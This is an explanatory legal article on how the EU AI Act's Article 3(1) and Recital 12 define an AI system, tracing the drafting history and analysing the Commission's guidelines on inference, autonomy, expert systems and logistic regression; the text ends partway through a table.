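# Recital 12 of the EU AI Act and the definition of an AI system

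## What Article 3(1) and Recital 12 say, and where the wording came from

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a handful of uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" ones such as credit scoring, and requires transparency for a few more. All of these rules apply to "AI systems". Article 3(1), which has applied since 2 February 2025, defines that term in one long sentence. Recital 12, a paragraph in the Act's preamble, explains the definition.

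The Act's rules on AI systems apply only to software that meets the definition. If a bank scores loan applicants with software that falls outside it, the bank has no obligations under those rules, however much the score matters to the applicant, though other law, such as data protection law, still applies. Few of the systems that meet the definition carry heavy duties. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) ("the Guidelines") state that the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements at all. This slightly overstates the point, since Article 4 expects everyone who supplies an AI system or uses one professionally to support AI literacy among their staff. General-purpose AI models, the large models underneath products like ChatGPT, have a separate definition and chapter.

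### The seven elements

The Commission breaks Article 3(1) into seven elements:

1. An AI system is machine-based.
2. It operates with "varying levels of autonomy", meaning some independence from people.
3. It may show adaptiveness after deployment, meaning that it learns and changes while in use.
4. It has objectives, explicit or implicit.
5. It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".
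6. Those outputs are things like predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.
7. The outputs can influence physical or virtual environments.

According to the Commission, a system need not have all seven elements throughout its life, because an element may be present only while developers build the system or only once it is in use.

Most of the seven elements exclude very little. An ordinary payroll program, for example, runs on a machine, pursues an objective and produces results that change people's bank balances. Adaptiveness is optional because the definition uses the word "may". Whether a program counts as an AI system therefore depends mostly on the fifth element, inference, which Recital 12 covers in more detail than anything else.

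### Recital 12, statement by statement

In Recital 12, the legislators first call for a definition that is clear, close to the work of international organisations, and flexible enough to keep up with the technology. The clarity and alignment are meant to give companies legal certainty and make the definition acceptable to other countries. The definition should rest on characteristics that distinguish AI from simpler, traditional software, and it should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", where "natural persons" means human beings.

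Recital 12 then describes the characteristic capability of AI systems to infer, which covers both obtaining outputs and deriving models or algorithms from inputs or data. Two families of technique make inference possible: machine learning, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. Inference goes beyond "basic data processing" because it enables learning, reasoning or modelling.

In Recital 12, "machine-based" means that the system runs on machines. The Commission reads this broadly, to include quantum computers and biological systems that compute. Objectives can be explicit or implicit, and they can differ from the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider has in mind. The Commission's example is a company's virtual assistant, whose objective is to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose might be to help one department with its work.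 Environments are the contexts in which AI systems operate, and outputs reflect the different functions the systems perform. Autonomy means some degree of independence from human involvement and some capability to run without human intervention. Adaptiveness means self-learning that changes the system during use. An AI system can stand alone or be part of a product, even if it isn't physically inside the product.

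### Machine learning, written rules and what lies between

A programmer could write a spam filter as a fixed instruction to move any message with the word "lottery" in its subject line to the junk folder. The computer then only carries out rules that a person wrote.

With machine learning, the developer instead collects a large set of emails that people have labelled as spam or not spam, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until its answers fit the labels. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and the filter can sort emails unlike any in the set. This method is called supervised learning. Other kinds of machine learning don't use human labels. For example, a system can group chemical compounds by similarity, learn language by predicting the next word in a text, or learn to grasp objects with a robot arm by trial and error, with a reward for success.

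Logic- and knowledge-based approaches fall between the two and are hard to classify. In an early medical expert system, doctors specified which symptoms point to which disease, and a reasoning engine applied that knowledge to reach a conclusion about a particular patient. *What is AI?*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Engineers gave it the rules of chess, which let it play legal moves but not good ones. Its good moves came largely from its ability to reason about how the game might continue.

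Rules can also be learned from data. Decision-tree learning, as the OECD notes, produces a tree of logical conditions, and the finished tree can look exactly like one a person wrote. So one cannot tell whether a program's rules came "solely" from humans without knowing how the developers made it.

Recital 12 excludes systems that run on rules people wrote but includes systems that reason from knowledge people wrote. Only its phrase about learning, reasoning or modelling helps to distinguish them.

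### What recitals and guidelines can do

The exclusion of human-written rules appears only in Recital 12, not in Article 3(1), so it matters how much legal force a recital has. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, addressed that question in a case about cattle.

The European Court of Justice case *Nilsson & Ors* (1998) arose after Swedish prosecutors charged three people over the insemination of cattle with semen from Belgian Blue bulls, a breed that the Swedish authorities associated with difficult calvings. An EU directive stopped member states from blocking semen from bulls that had passed the required tests in another member state. One of its recitals mentioned avoiding hereditary defects, and the Swedish court asked whether that recital allowed an exception. The European Court held that it did not, because a preamble "has no binding legal force" and nobody can rely on it to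 depart from the actual provisions. The Court still read the recital alongside the directive and found no contradiction, since the tests were the directive's way of keeping defects out.

The Court stated a second limit in *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), where it said that a recital cannot support a reading "clearly contrary" to a provision's wording. Within those limits, a recital can strongly influence how a provision is interpreted. *The Week Nº21* (2024) describes a case in which an Advocate General, an adviser to the Court, had to interpret "legal advisory services" in an EU regulation and found the only elements of a definition in a recital.

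Under the AI Act, a developer can therefore argue that a program running on human-written rules does not "infer", and cite the recital in support. This argument depends on whether "infers" can be read that way, and it probably can, because the word is vague. But a developer who concedes that a program infers cannot then rely on the recital to exclude it because people wrote its rules.

The Guidelines have even less legal force. Article 96(1)(f) requires the Commission to write them, but they are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges in them that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission approved the content of a draft, C(2025) 924, on 6 February 2025 and formally adopted the Guidelines as C(2025) 5053 on 29 July 2025. All 64 paragraphs are the same in both versions and only the cover differs, so criticism of the February text also applies to the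 final one. In *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025), the Commission promised to update the Guidelines as new questions and use cases arise.

The Court has had few chances to rule on any of this. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, identified two pending cases in May 2026, C-806/24 and C-245/25. Both concern Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, and Smith argues that neither can succeed on that basis yet. The first began when a telecoms company sued a customer in Bulgaria over unpaid bills. The customer replied that the company's automatic calculation of fees fell under the Act, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025). The Court could easily decide that case without ruling on whether the company's billing program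 is an AI system. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026) describes a question closer to the definition, namely whether "high-risk AI system" covers software that simulates a road accident from data an expert has entered.

### Three drafts and an OECD revision

The Commission's proposal for the Act, published on 21 April 2021, defined an AI system as software developed with one or more of the techniques listed in Annex I that could produce outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". The list had three entries: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches; and statistical approaches, along with Bayesian estimation, search and optimisation methods. The Commission could amend the list to keep the law up to date. Boone (2023), in *The challenge of defining artificial intelligence in the EU AI Act*,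 objected that the definition was broad enough to cover traditional software and that the Commission could change the scope of the law without going back to the legislature.

The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, responded to both objections in a compromise text of 25 November 2022, which ministers adopted as their position that December. The text removed Annex I, the Commission's power to amend it and the whole statistical category, and moved the other two families of technique into the definition itself. It also required a system to operate with "elements of autonomy" and to infer how to achieve its objectives. The stated goal was to distinguish AI from "more classical software systems". A recital in the same draft introduced the exclusion of human-written rules, in nearly its final wording. Boone complained that the Council did not define "infer" or say how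 much autonomy was enough.

Parliament's text of 14 June 2023 closely followed the OECD's 2019 definition. US legislation and the US standards institute had also followed that definition, so the text's main advantage was consistency with other countries' definitions. Parliament removed the named techniques, the inference requirement and the word "content", and it allowed objectives to be "explicit or implicit". The resulting definition covered machine-based systems with varying levels of autonomy that generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Boone preferred this version, mostly for its clarity, and thought that those three outputs were the most useful mark of an AI system. But software has produced predictions for decades, as the European Commission points out, and much of that software was not AI. Without the inference requirement, Parliament's text did little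 to exclude ordinary programs.

Then, on 8 November 2023, the OECD revised its own definition. The OECD gave a reason for each edit:

- It dropped "human-defined" and let objectives be explicit or implicit, because a model like ChatGPT picks up objectives in training that nobody programmed.
- It added inference from input to stress the role of input, which can be rules as well as data.
- It added "content" to make clear that generative AI is included.
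- It replaced "real" environments with "physical" ones, on the ground that virtual environments are real too.
- It added adaptiveness for systems that go on changing after deployment, such as recommender systems.

The OECD also wanted to align its definition with the rules then being developed in the EU and Japan. Boone noticed that the main changes had already appeared in EU drafts: "content" in the Commission's, "infers" in the Council's, and "explicit or implicit" in Parliament's. The new OECD wording that the EU's negotiators then adopted therefore came partly from the EU's own drafts.

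Parliament and Council reached political agreement in December 2023. The final Article 3(1) is the OECD's text with a few changes. The named techniques moved from the definition to Recital 12, which also kept the Council's exclusion of human-written rules. The Guidelines' list of logic- and knowledge-based approaches repeats the entry in the old Annex I almost word for word, and adds search and optimisation methods from the category that the Council deleted.

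The Act combines the OECD's definition with an exclusion from the Council, and the two have different purposes. The OECD calls its definition inclusive, covering systems from simple to complex. One of its examples of a system with implicit objectives is a driving system with a rule to stop at red lights, which is the kind of rule people typically write. The OECD expected that anyone applying the definition in a specific context might need further criteria to narrow it. The Council's exclusion of systems based on rules defined solely by people is such a criterion, but it is in a recital, which cannot override the definition in Article 3(1).

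### The Act and the OECD compared

| Clause | OECD, November 2023 | AI Act, Article 3(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | "a machine-based system" | Same |
| Autonomy | In a separate sentence: systems vary in autonomy | In the definition: "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| Adaptiveness | In the same separate sentence: systems vary in adaptiveness | In the definition: "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |
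| Objectives | "explicit or implicit" | Same |
| Inference | Infers from input how to generate outputs | Same |
| Outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, as examples | Same |
| Effect | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Same |

The only real difference between the OECD's definition and the Act's is where they put autonomy and adaptiveness. The OECD mentions them in a second sentence, which describes how AI systems differ from one another and does not obviously set a condition that a system could fail. In the Act, autonomy is part of the definition, and the Commission treats it as a necessary condition.

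The Act also keeps the phrase "operate with varying levels", which came into Parliament's draft from the OECD's 2019 definition. The OECD later dropped it because readers might think it described one system whose autonomy changes over time. Recital 12 removes most of the ambiguity by requiring only some degree of independence.

Article 3(1) has not changed since. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act in July 2026. Within Article 3, it rewrote the definition of "safety component" in point 14 and added two definitions of smaller companies, points 14a and 14b. The marked-up text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows the same three changes and no others. The legislators were concerned that the old wording of point 14 could class more systems as high-risk than the dangers justified, and they addressed this by narrowing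 a term in the high-risk rules rather than the definition of an AI system.

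## Autonomy, adaptiveness and inference

According to Villalobos-Quesada's September 2026 workshop paper, *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, payroll programs, tax calculators, rule-based spell checkers and appointment schedulers meet at least four of the seven elements in Article 3(1): the machine, objectives, outputs and influence on an environment.

The four elements are weak for different reasons. Every program runs on a machine. Objectives can be explicit or implicit, and any program written for a reason has one or the other. The list of outputs begins with "such as", so it is open-ended. The outputs only have to be able to influence something, with no minimum effect. The European Commission writes that AI systems "actively impact" their environments, but it counts data flows among those environments. Linklaters' *EU*, a law firm's commentary on the Guidelines, finds it unclear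 what this requires beyond producing an output.

### Objectives and intended purpose

The objectives element excludes few systems, but a system's objectives are easy to confuse with its "intended purpose", which matters a great deal elsewhere in the Act. An objective is internal to the system. A developer may specify it directly, for example as a cost function to minimise. It can also be implicit in the training data, and the OECD notes that the engineers may then not know what it is. Some recommender systems narrow their objectives only during use, as they learn a user's preferences.

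The intended purpose depends instead on the context and conditions in which the provider means people to use the system. Villalobos-Quesada's test case is SPIDeRR, a system not yet deployed, whose objective is to estimate from a person's answers to an online questionnaire how likely that person is to have one of several rheumatic diseases. Its intended purpose is to give patients and doctors a risk score. An insurer could use the same model with the same objective for a very different purpose.

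A system's intended purpose helps decide which obligations apply to it, but not whether it is an AI system. In C-245/25, the pending Bulgarian case about an expert witness's software, one question is whether the software belongs in the high-risk category for courts. That category covers systems "intended to be used by a judicial authority or on their behalf". EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* concludes that this wording, read literally, excludes software used by a court-appointed expert. Even if the Court agreed, the software could still be an AI system.

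### Autonomy

Recital 12 requires only "some degree of independence" from people and doesn't specify how much. The European Commission describes a scale from systems in which people do everything through manual controls to systems that need no people, and it excludes only the fully manual ones. A crane that moves only while someone holds the lever would presumably fail the test, but very little software works that way.

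If autonomy means running without a human controlling it, ordinary software is autonomous. As Linklaters points out, most programs run automatically once they are written, and Microsoft Word needs no ongoing intervention from Microsoft. A tax calculator would also qualify, since its user types in an income and the program does the rest. The Commission accepts that a system can be autonomous even if a person enters all of its inputs by hand.

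The Guidelines also contain a narrower idea of autonomy, that an autonomous system generates an output which no human has "explicitly and exactly specified". It is unclear whether the tax calculator meets this condition, because somebody wrote the formula that determines exactly what each taxpayer owes, but not the individual amounts. If writing the formula doesn't count as specifying the output, the calculator is autonomous and the narrower reading excludes nothing more than the broader one. If it does count, a system is autonomous only when people didn't write its formula, which is more or less the test for inference. The Commission comes close to accepting this when it states that autonomy and inference "go hand in hand". But it also states that autonomy does not depend on a specific technique such as machine learning, which fits the broader reading better.

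The recital refers to "some degree" of independence, but the Guidelines change this to "some reasonable degree" without explaining what is reasonable. Villalobos-Quesada also asks whether to judge the whole system or each operation separately, which could matter for SPIDeRR. Once the researchers had started training, the computer adjusted the model's numbers by itself. In use, a person starts every calculation and supplies every answer, and the sums are simple enough to do by hand. Villalobos-Quesada therefore considers the system's autonomy in use very limited or absent. This seems too strict given what the Commission accepts about manual inputs, and SPIDeRR probably has enough autonomy under the Commission's approach.

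### Adaptiveness

An adaptive system keeps learning while people use it, so the same input can produce a different output later. The word "may" in the definition makes adaptiveness optional, so a model that is frozen after training, such as SPIDeRR or a spam filter that is never updated, can still qualify. If adaptiveness were compulsory, a company could take a system out of the Act by switching off its learning before release, and a large language model whose parameters stay fixed after release would not be an AI system.

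Adaptiveness also matters to regulators because it makes a system much harder to check. The OECD explains that test results from the time of release may no longer hold once the system has changed, so someone has to obtain assurances about all its future versions.

Linklaters asks whether adaptiveness might still be an indicator of AI even though it isn't a requirement. The Commission calls it "not a decisive condition", which doesn't quite answer the question. Elsewhere in the Guidelines, the Commission suggests that some systems fall outside the definition partly because of their limited capacity to "adjust autonomously their output". That capacity is hard to distinguish from adaptiveness. A court that gave weight to it could treat a frozen model's lack of adaptiveness as a reason to find that it isn't an AI system, even though Article 3(1) makes adaptiveness optional.

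### What a system infers, and when

The two capabilities that Recital 12 calls inference belong mainly to different periods in a system's life. A system obtains outputs mostly in the use phase, after deployment, and derives models or algorithms mostly in the building phase. Other fields use the same word differently, as the spam filter shows:

| Sense of "inference" | What it means for a spam filter | Phase |
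|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineering | Running a new email through the finished model | Use |
| Statistics | Estimating from a sample of emails how strongly each word is associated with spam | Building |
| ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard on AI terminology | Reasoning from known premises to a conclusion | Either |
| Recital 12 | Deriving the model from labelled emails, and obtaining a label for a new one | Both |

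The Commission states that Recital 12 does not contradict the ISO standard. The standard would be difficult to contradict because a "premise" in it can be a fact, a rule, a model, a feature or raw data. A tax calculator that calculates a bill from a tax rate and an income arguably infers in this sense.

The wording of Article 3(1) is more unusual. An AI system infers "how to generate outputs", which suggests that it works out a method as well as an answer. The OECD, which wrote the phrase, has explained it in two ways. In its first explanation of the 2023 wording, a neural network that recognises objects in images infers how to generate its output when it passes the pixels through its layers. This is what engineers mean by inference, and the word "how" adds nothing to it.

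The OECD's explanatory memorandum of 2024 went further. It acknowledged that inference usually means producing an output after deployment, but it read "infer how to generate outputs" as "also referring to the build phase", in which developers or algorithms derive a model from inputs or data. This reading fits the OECD's broad definition of input, which includes training data as well as the knowledge, rules and code that people put into a system during development. On this reading, the "how" for the spam filter is the model, the method of getting from an email to a label.

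The European Commission adopts the OECD's later reading, but less carefully. In one paragraph of its Guidelines, it writes that inference includes the building phase. In another, it drops the OECD's "also" and writes that the phrase from Article 3(1) refers to the building phase, in which it describes the system as deriving outputs rather than models. Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) observes that the wording of Article 3(1) alone would suggest looking at deployment.

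Both the building phase and the use phase have to count for the definition to cover what Recital 12 describes. A frozen model does not work out a new method during use. SPIDeRR, for example, only puts a patient's answers into a fixed formula. If "how" were read strictly and only the use phase counted, neither SPIDeRR nor a large language model with fixed weights would infer. If only the building phase counted, a hand-built expert system would have trouble qualifying, because people produced its model.

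But if both phases count as inference, so that obtaining an output is enough, every program infers. Only Recital 12's requirement of "learning, reasoning or modelling" and its exclusion of human-written rules would then keep ordinary software outside the definition.

### Rules that people wrote

The conflict between that exclusion and the recital's inclusion of knowledge-based approaches needs three premises:

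1. The definition should not cover systems based on rules that people alone defined to execute operations automatically.
2. Logic- and knowledge-based approaches enable inference, so systems built with them can be AI systems.
3. In many knowledge-based systems, people wrote all the rules.

Recital 12 both excludes and includes hand-built expert systems. It excludes systems based on rules defined solely by people, but includes systems that infer from encoded knowledge, and a hand-built expert system infers from knowledge that people have encoded as rules. The European Commission accepts that last point. Its *Frequently Asked Questions*, which take account of the 2026 amendments, describe these systems as learning from "rules, facts and relationships encoded by human experts". Data Protection Report, a legal blog, finds that the Guidelines have "replicated and magnified" the contradiction.

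The Council's 2022 text already excluded human-written rules and, in a neighbouring recital, described a typical knowledge-based system as a knowledge base, which human experts usually encode, together with an inference engine that extracts new information from it. The apparent conflict therefore did not come from merging different drafts. The drafters presumably thought that the description was compatible with the exclusion.

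Suppose a country taxes income under three rules. Anyone who spends more than 183 days there in a year is a resident. A resident with a child under 18 gets an allowance of €3,000. A resident pays 20% of income after allowances. Someone who spent 200 days in the country, has a nine-year-old and earned €40,000 owes 20% of €37,000, which is €7,400.

A programmer could write this as fixed steps: check the days, check the child's age, subtract the allowance, multiply by 0.2. Or the programmer could store the three rules as a list and give them to a general-purpose inference engine. The engine compares the rules with the facts it has. From the 200 days it derives that the person is a resident. It uses that fact to apply the allowance rule, then uses the allowance to calculate the tax. Programmers call this chaining. The programmer doesn't specify the order in which the engine uses the rules, but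 the two programs give the same answer for every taxpayer.

On the strictest reading, neither calculator is an AI system, because people wrote every rule in it. Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues (2024) take roughly this view in *AI Act for the Working Programmer*. They argue that the recital's words about logic need a narrower meaning, because almost any program uses logic on a symbolic representation of some task. They rely on the word "how" to supply that meaning. A compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, can be extremely complex, but it doesn't infer how to decide its outputs. Neither does a system that decides asylum claims by applying human-defined rules directly, despite the high stakes. It would be AI if it first inferred a method for deciding claims and then applied that method. Hermanns and colleagues doubt that a purely logic-based system can do this, and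 the logicians they informally asked did not support the idea either. Orrick's summary of inference, as creating output "without being bound solely by human-defined rules", would also exclude both calculators.

On this reading, the category of logic- and knowledge-based approaches covers very little. Systems that learn logical rules from data would still count, but they already count as machine learning. Automated planners may fit the category better than Hermanns and colleagues allow, since a planner takes a goal and a list of possible actions and works out a sequence of steps that nobody wrote. Most early medical expert systems would be excluded, although they are the Commission's prominent example of the category. Hermanns and colleagues leave some room for them in a footnote about expert systems that draw elaborate inferences from an extensive knowledge base.

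**Only the inference engine is an AI system.** One can also read the recital as distinguishing between the two programs. In the fixed-step calculator, human-written rules "automatically execute operations". The engine instead infers from encoded knowledge and works out which rule to apply next, which gives some meaning to the word "how" in Article 3(1). This reading probably fits the wording best, and it matches the Council's description of an inference engine. It is also consistent with the limited force of recitals, because a system that infers under Article 3(1) is still an AI system, whoever wrote its rules.

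Making the Act's scope depend on whether software chooses its own order of operations is odd policy. The two calculators make the same mistakes and affect taxpayers in the same way, yet a developer could leave the Act's scope by rewriting the rules by hand as fixed steps. The test may also cover too much. A spreadsheet determines which formula to calculate first, and a database program determines how to carry out a query that only describes the desired result. The Commission treats standard spreadsheets and simple database searches as basic data processing, so choosing an order of operations can't be enough by itself to make software an AI system.

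Data Protection Report suggests that the Commission means to exclude systems that use "basic" rules and include those that use complex ones, whoever wrote the rules. The Guidelines give this reading some support, since they attribute "more sophisticated reasoning" to AI systems, including reasoning from expert-defined rules. There is also a policy argument for including complex rule-based systems. The legal scholar Krönke, whom Hermanns and colleagues cite for the opposing view, argues that such systems can carry risks typical of AI, such as a lack of transparency.

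In both versions, the three-rule calculator would then fall outside the definition, while a program covering an entire national tax code might fall within it. That tracks risk better than the choice of programming method does. But Recital 12 makes no exception for long lists of human-written rules, the Commission sets no numerical threshold for complexity, and it would be hard to explain why a compiler remains outside the definition. The proposal in the European Law Institute's *ELI Webinar on the Definition and Regulation of AI Systems* (2025) would at least make the amount of built-in knowledge an explicit factor.

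The Commission's treatment of expert systems does not fully match any of these readings. Paragraph 39 of the Guidelines counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI. Paragraph 55 mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" among the software that cannot handle anything as complex as driving a car. Both statements can be true if some medical expert systems reason and others only look up answers, but the Commission gives no test for telling them apart. The comparison with driving doesn't help, since the early diagnostic systems in paragraph 39 couldn't have driven a car either. A company that sells an old diagnostic program could cite either paragraph, depending on whether it wants the program to count as AI.

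Among cases at the Court of Justice of the EU, the closest real counterpart to the tax calculator is the Bulgarian telecoms company's billing software. In *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), a Sofia court asks whether the customer has the right to know which parameters the company used to generate its invoices. If the billing software only applies a tariff to recorded usage, it is a calculator that follows fixed steps. In its *Order of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 18 December 2025* (2025), the Court of Justice rejected the same Sofia court's request in another case involving the company as manifestly inadmissible because it contained too little information.

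## The systems the Commission's guidelines exclude

In paragraphs 40 to 51 of the Guidelines, the European Commission describes four groups of systems that fall outside the definition. It accepts that some of them can infer "in a narrow manner".

The first group consists of systems that improve mathematical optimisation, the search for values that make some quantity as small or as large as possible. The Commission excludes them because, in its view, they don't go beyond basic data processing. One of its examples is a weather model that simulates the atmosphere from the laws of physics but uses machine learning to approximate turbulence. The machine learning speeds up the forecast, but the model still relies on those laws.

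The guidelines also exclude basic data processing systems, which follow fixed, explicit instructions and involve no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. One example is a database query that finds every customer who bought a certain product last month. This group includes software that only describes data, tests hypotheses or draws charts. A sales dashboard, for example, can show totals and trends, but it doesn't recommend which products to promote.

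Classical heuristics are rules of thumb for finding a good enough answer when the exact one would take too long. The Commission excludes them because they apply predefined rules instead of learning from data, and may adapt and generalise less well than systems that learn. Its example is a chess program that uses the minimax algorithm.

Finally, the Commission excludes simple prediction systems because of their performance, though it concedes that they may technically rely on machine learning. One example is a system that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as the average of last week's temperatures.

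The exclusion of basic data processing mostly repeats Recital 12. The reasons for the other three are harder to reconcile with the Act.

### Inference that does not count

Under Recital 12, a system that can infer goes beyond basic data processing, because inference enables learning, reasoning or modelling. But paragraph 42 of the Guidelines states that the models in the optimisation group "have the capacity to infer" and yet do not go beyond basic data processing. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), a statement from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), calls this a contradiction, since the recital requires only one of learning, reasoning or modelling.

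Recital 12 does not distinguish a lesser kind of inference, so it would not support a reply from the Commission that narrow inference doesn't count. The turbulence example also doesn't fit the Commission's own description of basic data processing, which rules out learning at any stage, because the model learned its approximation of turbulence from data.

Paragraph 45 contains a better reason for excluding the weather model. The Commission distinguishes adjustments that improve a system's computational performance from adjustments to its "decision making models". The weather model fits the first category well because its learned part only replaces a slow calculation with a quick one. A model that learned to forecast from past weather without the physics would presumably not be excluded for this reason.

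The Commission's other main example is a satellite network that uses machine learning to predict traffic and allocate power and bandwidth. It fits less well because the predictions help determine what the network does, which looks more like making a decision than speeding one up.

The label "mathematical optimisation" doesn't distinguish the excluded systems from AI systems either. As Linklaters points out, many AI tools just solve optimisation problems. Training a neural network, for example, means adjusting its parameters to minimise its errors. ICCL notes that the Commission itself gives optimising a cost function as an example of an AI system's explicit objective.

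### Long use and weak performance

Under paragraph 42 of the guidelines, use of a system "in consolidated manner for many years" is a sign of basic data processing. Neither Article 3(1) nor Recital 12 mentions a system's age. ICCL calls the reasoning bizarre and considers the length of use irrelevant.

A technique's age is weak evidence of whether the guidelines exclude it. Recital 12 contrasts AI with "simpler traditional software", and traditional software tends to be old, but old techniques aren't necessarily simple. Medical expert systems date from the 1970s, and the Commission counts early ones as AI. If age mattered much, every successful technique would eventually leave the Act's scope, even if its effects on people stayed the same.

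The performance criterion in paragraph 49 excludes every system whose "performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". Read literally, this depends on whether a simpler method could perform as well, not on how the system works. A large neural network that predicts a shop's sales no better than the shop's historical average would fall outside the definition. A developer could therefore avoid the rules by building a system that performs poorly, even though an inaccurate credit score can harm an applicant more than an accurate one.

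Villalobos-Quesada also observes that the Commission sets no performance threshold. It doesn't define what a basic statistical learning rule is either. All of its examples use averages or similarly trivial estimates, so it probably meant to exclude only systems that do little more than calculate an average. That exclusion would be reasonable, but it would depend on a system's method, so the Commission should not have made performance a criterion.

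### The chess program

A minimax program works through its own legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own replies to those, and so on for several turns. It scores the positions it reaches with a formula, for example by counting pieces. It picks the move with the best guaranteed score, on the assumption that the opponent always chooses the reply that is worst for the program. People wrote the formula but did not specify which move to play in that position.

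Minimax is a search method, and paragraph 39 of the Guidelines lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based approaches that enable inference. Deep Blue, the OECD's example of a system that reasons about how a game might continue, also used minimax.

The Commission writes that a minimax program can assess positions without prior learning from data, but a hand-built medical expert system also works without such learning. Excluding every system that doesn't learn from data would remove all the logic- and knowledge-based approaches that Recital 12 includes. The Commission's remark that heuristics may lack adaptability doesn't provide a workable test either, because the Act makes adaptiveness optional.

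Databases raise a similar problem. Paragraph 39 lists sorting, searching and matching among the ways knowledge-based systems "reason", while paragraph 46 treats sorting and filtering a database as basic data processing. The difference may be that these operations count as reasoning only when a system applies them to expert knowledge, but then the chess program would also fall within the definition of an AI system, because its scoring formula is expert knowledge about chess.

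### Logistic regression

The most consequential borderline case is logistic regression, because lenders often use it for credit scoring, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. The model estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

P(y = 1 | x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For a lender, y = 1 means the borrower defaults, and x is a list of facts about the borrower. The model multiplies each fact by a weight from the list w, then adds up the results and a constant, b. The function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1.

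Suppose a bank uses two facts, the number of late payments and monthly income in thousands of euros. Training produces weights of 1 and −0.2, and a constant of −2. For someone with two late payments and an income of €5,000, the total is 2 − 1 − 2 = −1, which σ turns into a default probability of about 27%. With the same income and no late payments, the total is −3 and the probability is about 5%.

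People decide what counts as a default, which facts to include, that the model will use a weighted sum and σ, and which measure of error training should minimise. Only the values of w and b come from the data.

Once trained, the model applies fixed rules, as a tax calculator does, and a clerk could do the sums by hand. But an algorithm derived the model's weight for a late payment from data, whereas a legislature chose the tax rate. People therefore did not "solely" define the model's rules, so Recital 12's exclusion of human-written rules doesn't seem to apply. The recital's description of inference does seem to apply, because it covers deriving models from data.

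The drafting history supports the same conclusion. The Council's compromise draft listed logistic regression as a machine learning technique, as Poretschkin (2026) notes in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, a June 2026 paper from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems. The Council had deleted the separate category of statistical approaches, but it put logistic regression back in a recital that described learning as optimising a model's parameters from data, which is what fitting a regression involves. The final Act doesn't mention logistic regression, but this is weak evidence that the legislators wanted to exclude it, since the draft's list of other machine learning techniques disappeared as well.

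### Two readings of paragraph 42

Paragraph 42 excludes systems that improve optimisation or that accelerate and approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression". This exclusion could cover regression models themselves, or only tools that speed up their computation.

The first reading spread quickly. On the day the Guidelines came out, Bertuzzi's (2025) *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU’s definition of AI system* reported that the Commission had excluded systems based on logistic regression, as banks had asked. *What is an AI system?*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, also lists linear regression among the excluded tools. The Commission's explanation supports this reading. Its comment that "those models" can infer makes most sense if the models are regressions. So does its reference to long use, since a new machine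 learning tool that speeds up an old method hasn't been around for many years.

Villalobos-Quesada prefers the second reading and thinks the Commission was probably not trying to exclude regression directly. The grammar of the sentence favours this view, because regression appears as an example of the methods that the excluded systems accelerate. The heading and the detailed examples are also about improving or speeding up calculations. ICCL adds an argument from paragraph 45. If an authority used logistic regression to decide who is eligible for public benefits, fitting the regression would adjust the model that makes the decision, not merely speed up a computation.

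Neither reading makes the paragraph coherent. Poretschkin points out that fitting a regression involves optimisation, but so does fitting any other machine learning model, and that regression models generally have nothing to do with improving or accelerating optimisation methods. The second reading is probably better because it fits the examples and avoids a conflict with Recital 12. A court that started from the Act itself could include regression in the definition even if the Commission meant to exclude it.

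Supervisors didn't regard the question as settled. In *AI's impact on banking*, a newsletter article from the European Central Bank's supervisory arm, Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) surveyed the AI methods of 13 banks. They wrote in November 2025, nine months after the Guidelines appeared, that there was "no clarity yet" on whether logistic regression counts as AI under the Act. In its *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 13 March 2026* (2026), the ECB asked for linear and logistic regression to be expressly excluded from the high-risk category when banks use them for credit scoring, and suggested clarifying the Guidelines too. The request would have been largely unnecessary if paragraph 42 had already clearly excluded both methods.

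The Commission could have cleared this up in May 2026, but the general principles in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state only that a system must first meet the definition in Article 3(1), and refer readers back to the existing Guidelines. In *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), DLA Piper welcomes the draft's explanation of creditworthiness but finds that financial firms often struggle with the earlier question of whether their systems are AI systems at all. The law firm also wants clarity about later modifications that could turn software outside the definition into a high-risk AI system.

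### Levels of inference

Poretschkin proposes to replace the yes-or-no question with a scale that measures how much of a system's method comes from data:

| Level | What the data determine | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about the method | Hard-coded rules, fixed descriptive statistics |
| 1 | Numbers within a fixed formula | Linear and logistic regression |
| 2 | Which of several predefined structures to use | Regression with automatic selection of inputs |
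| 3a | A new, explicit structure | Decision trees, rule learning |
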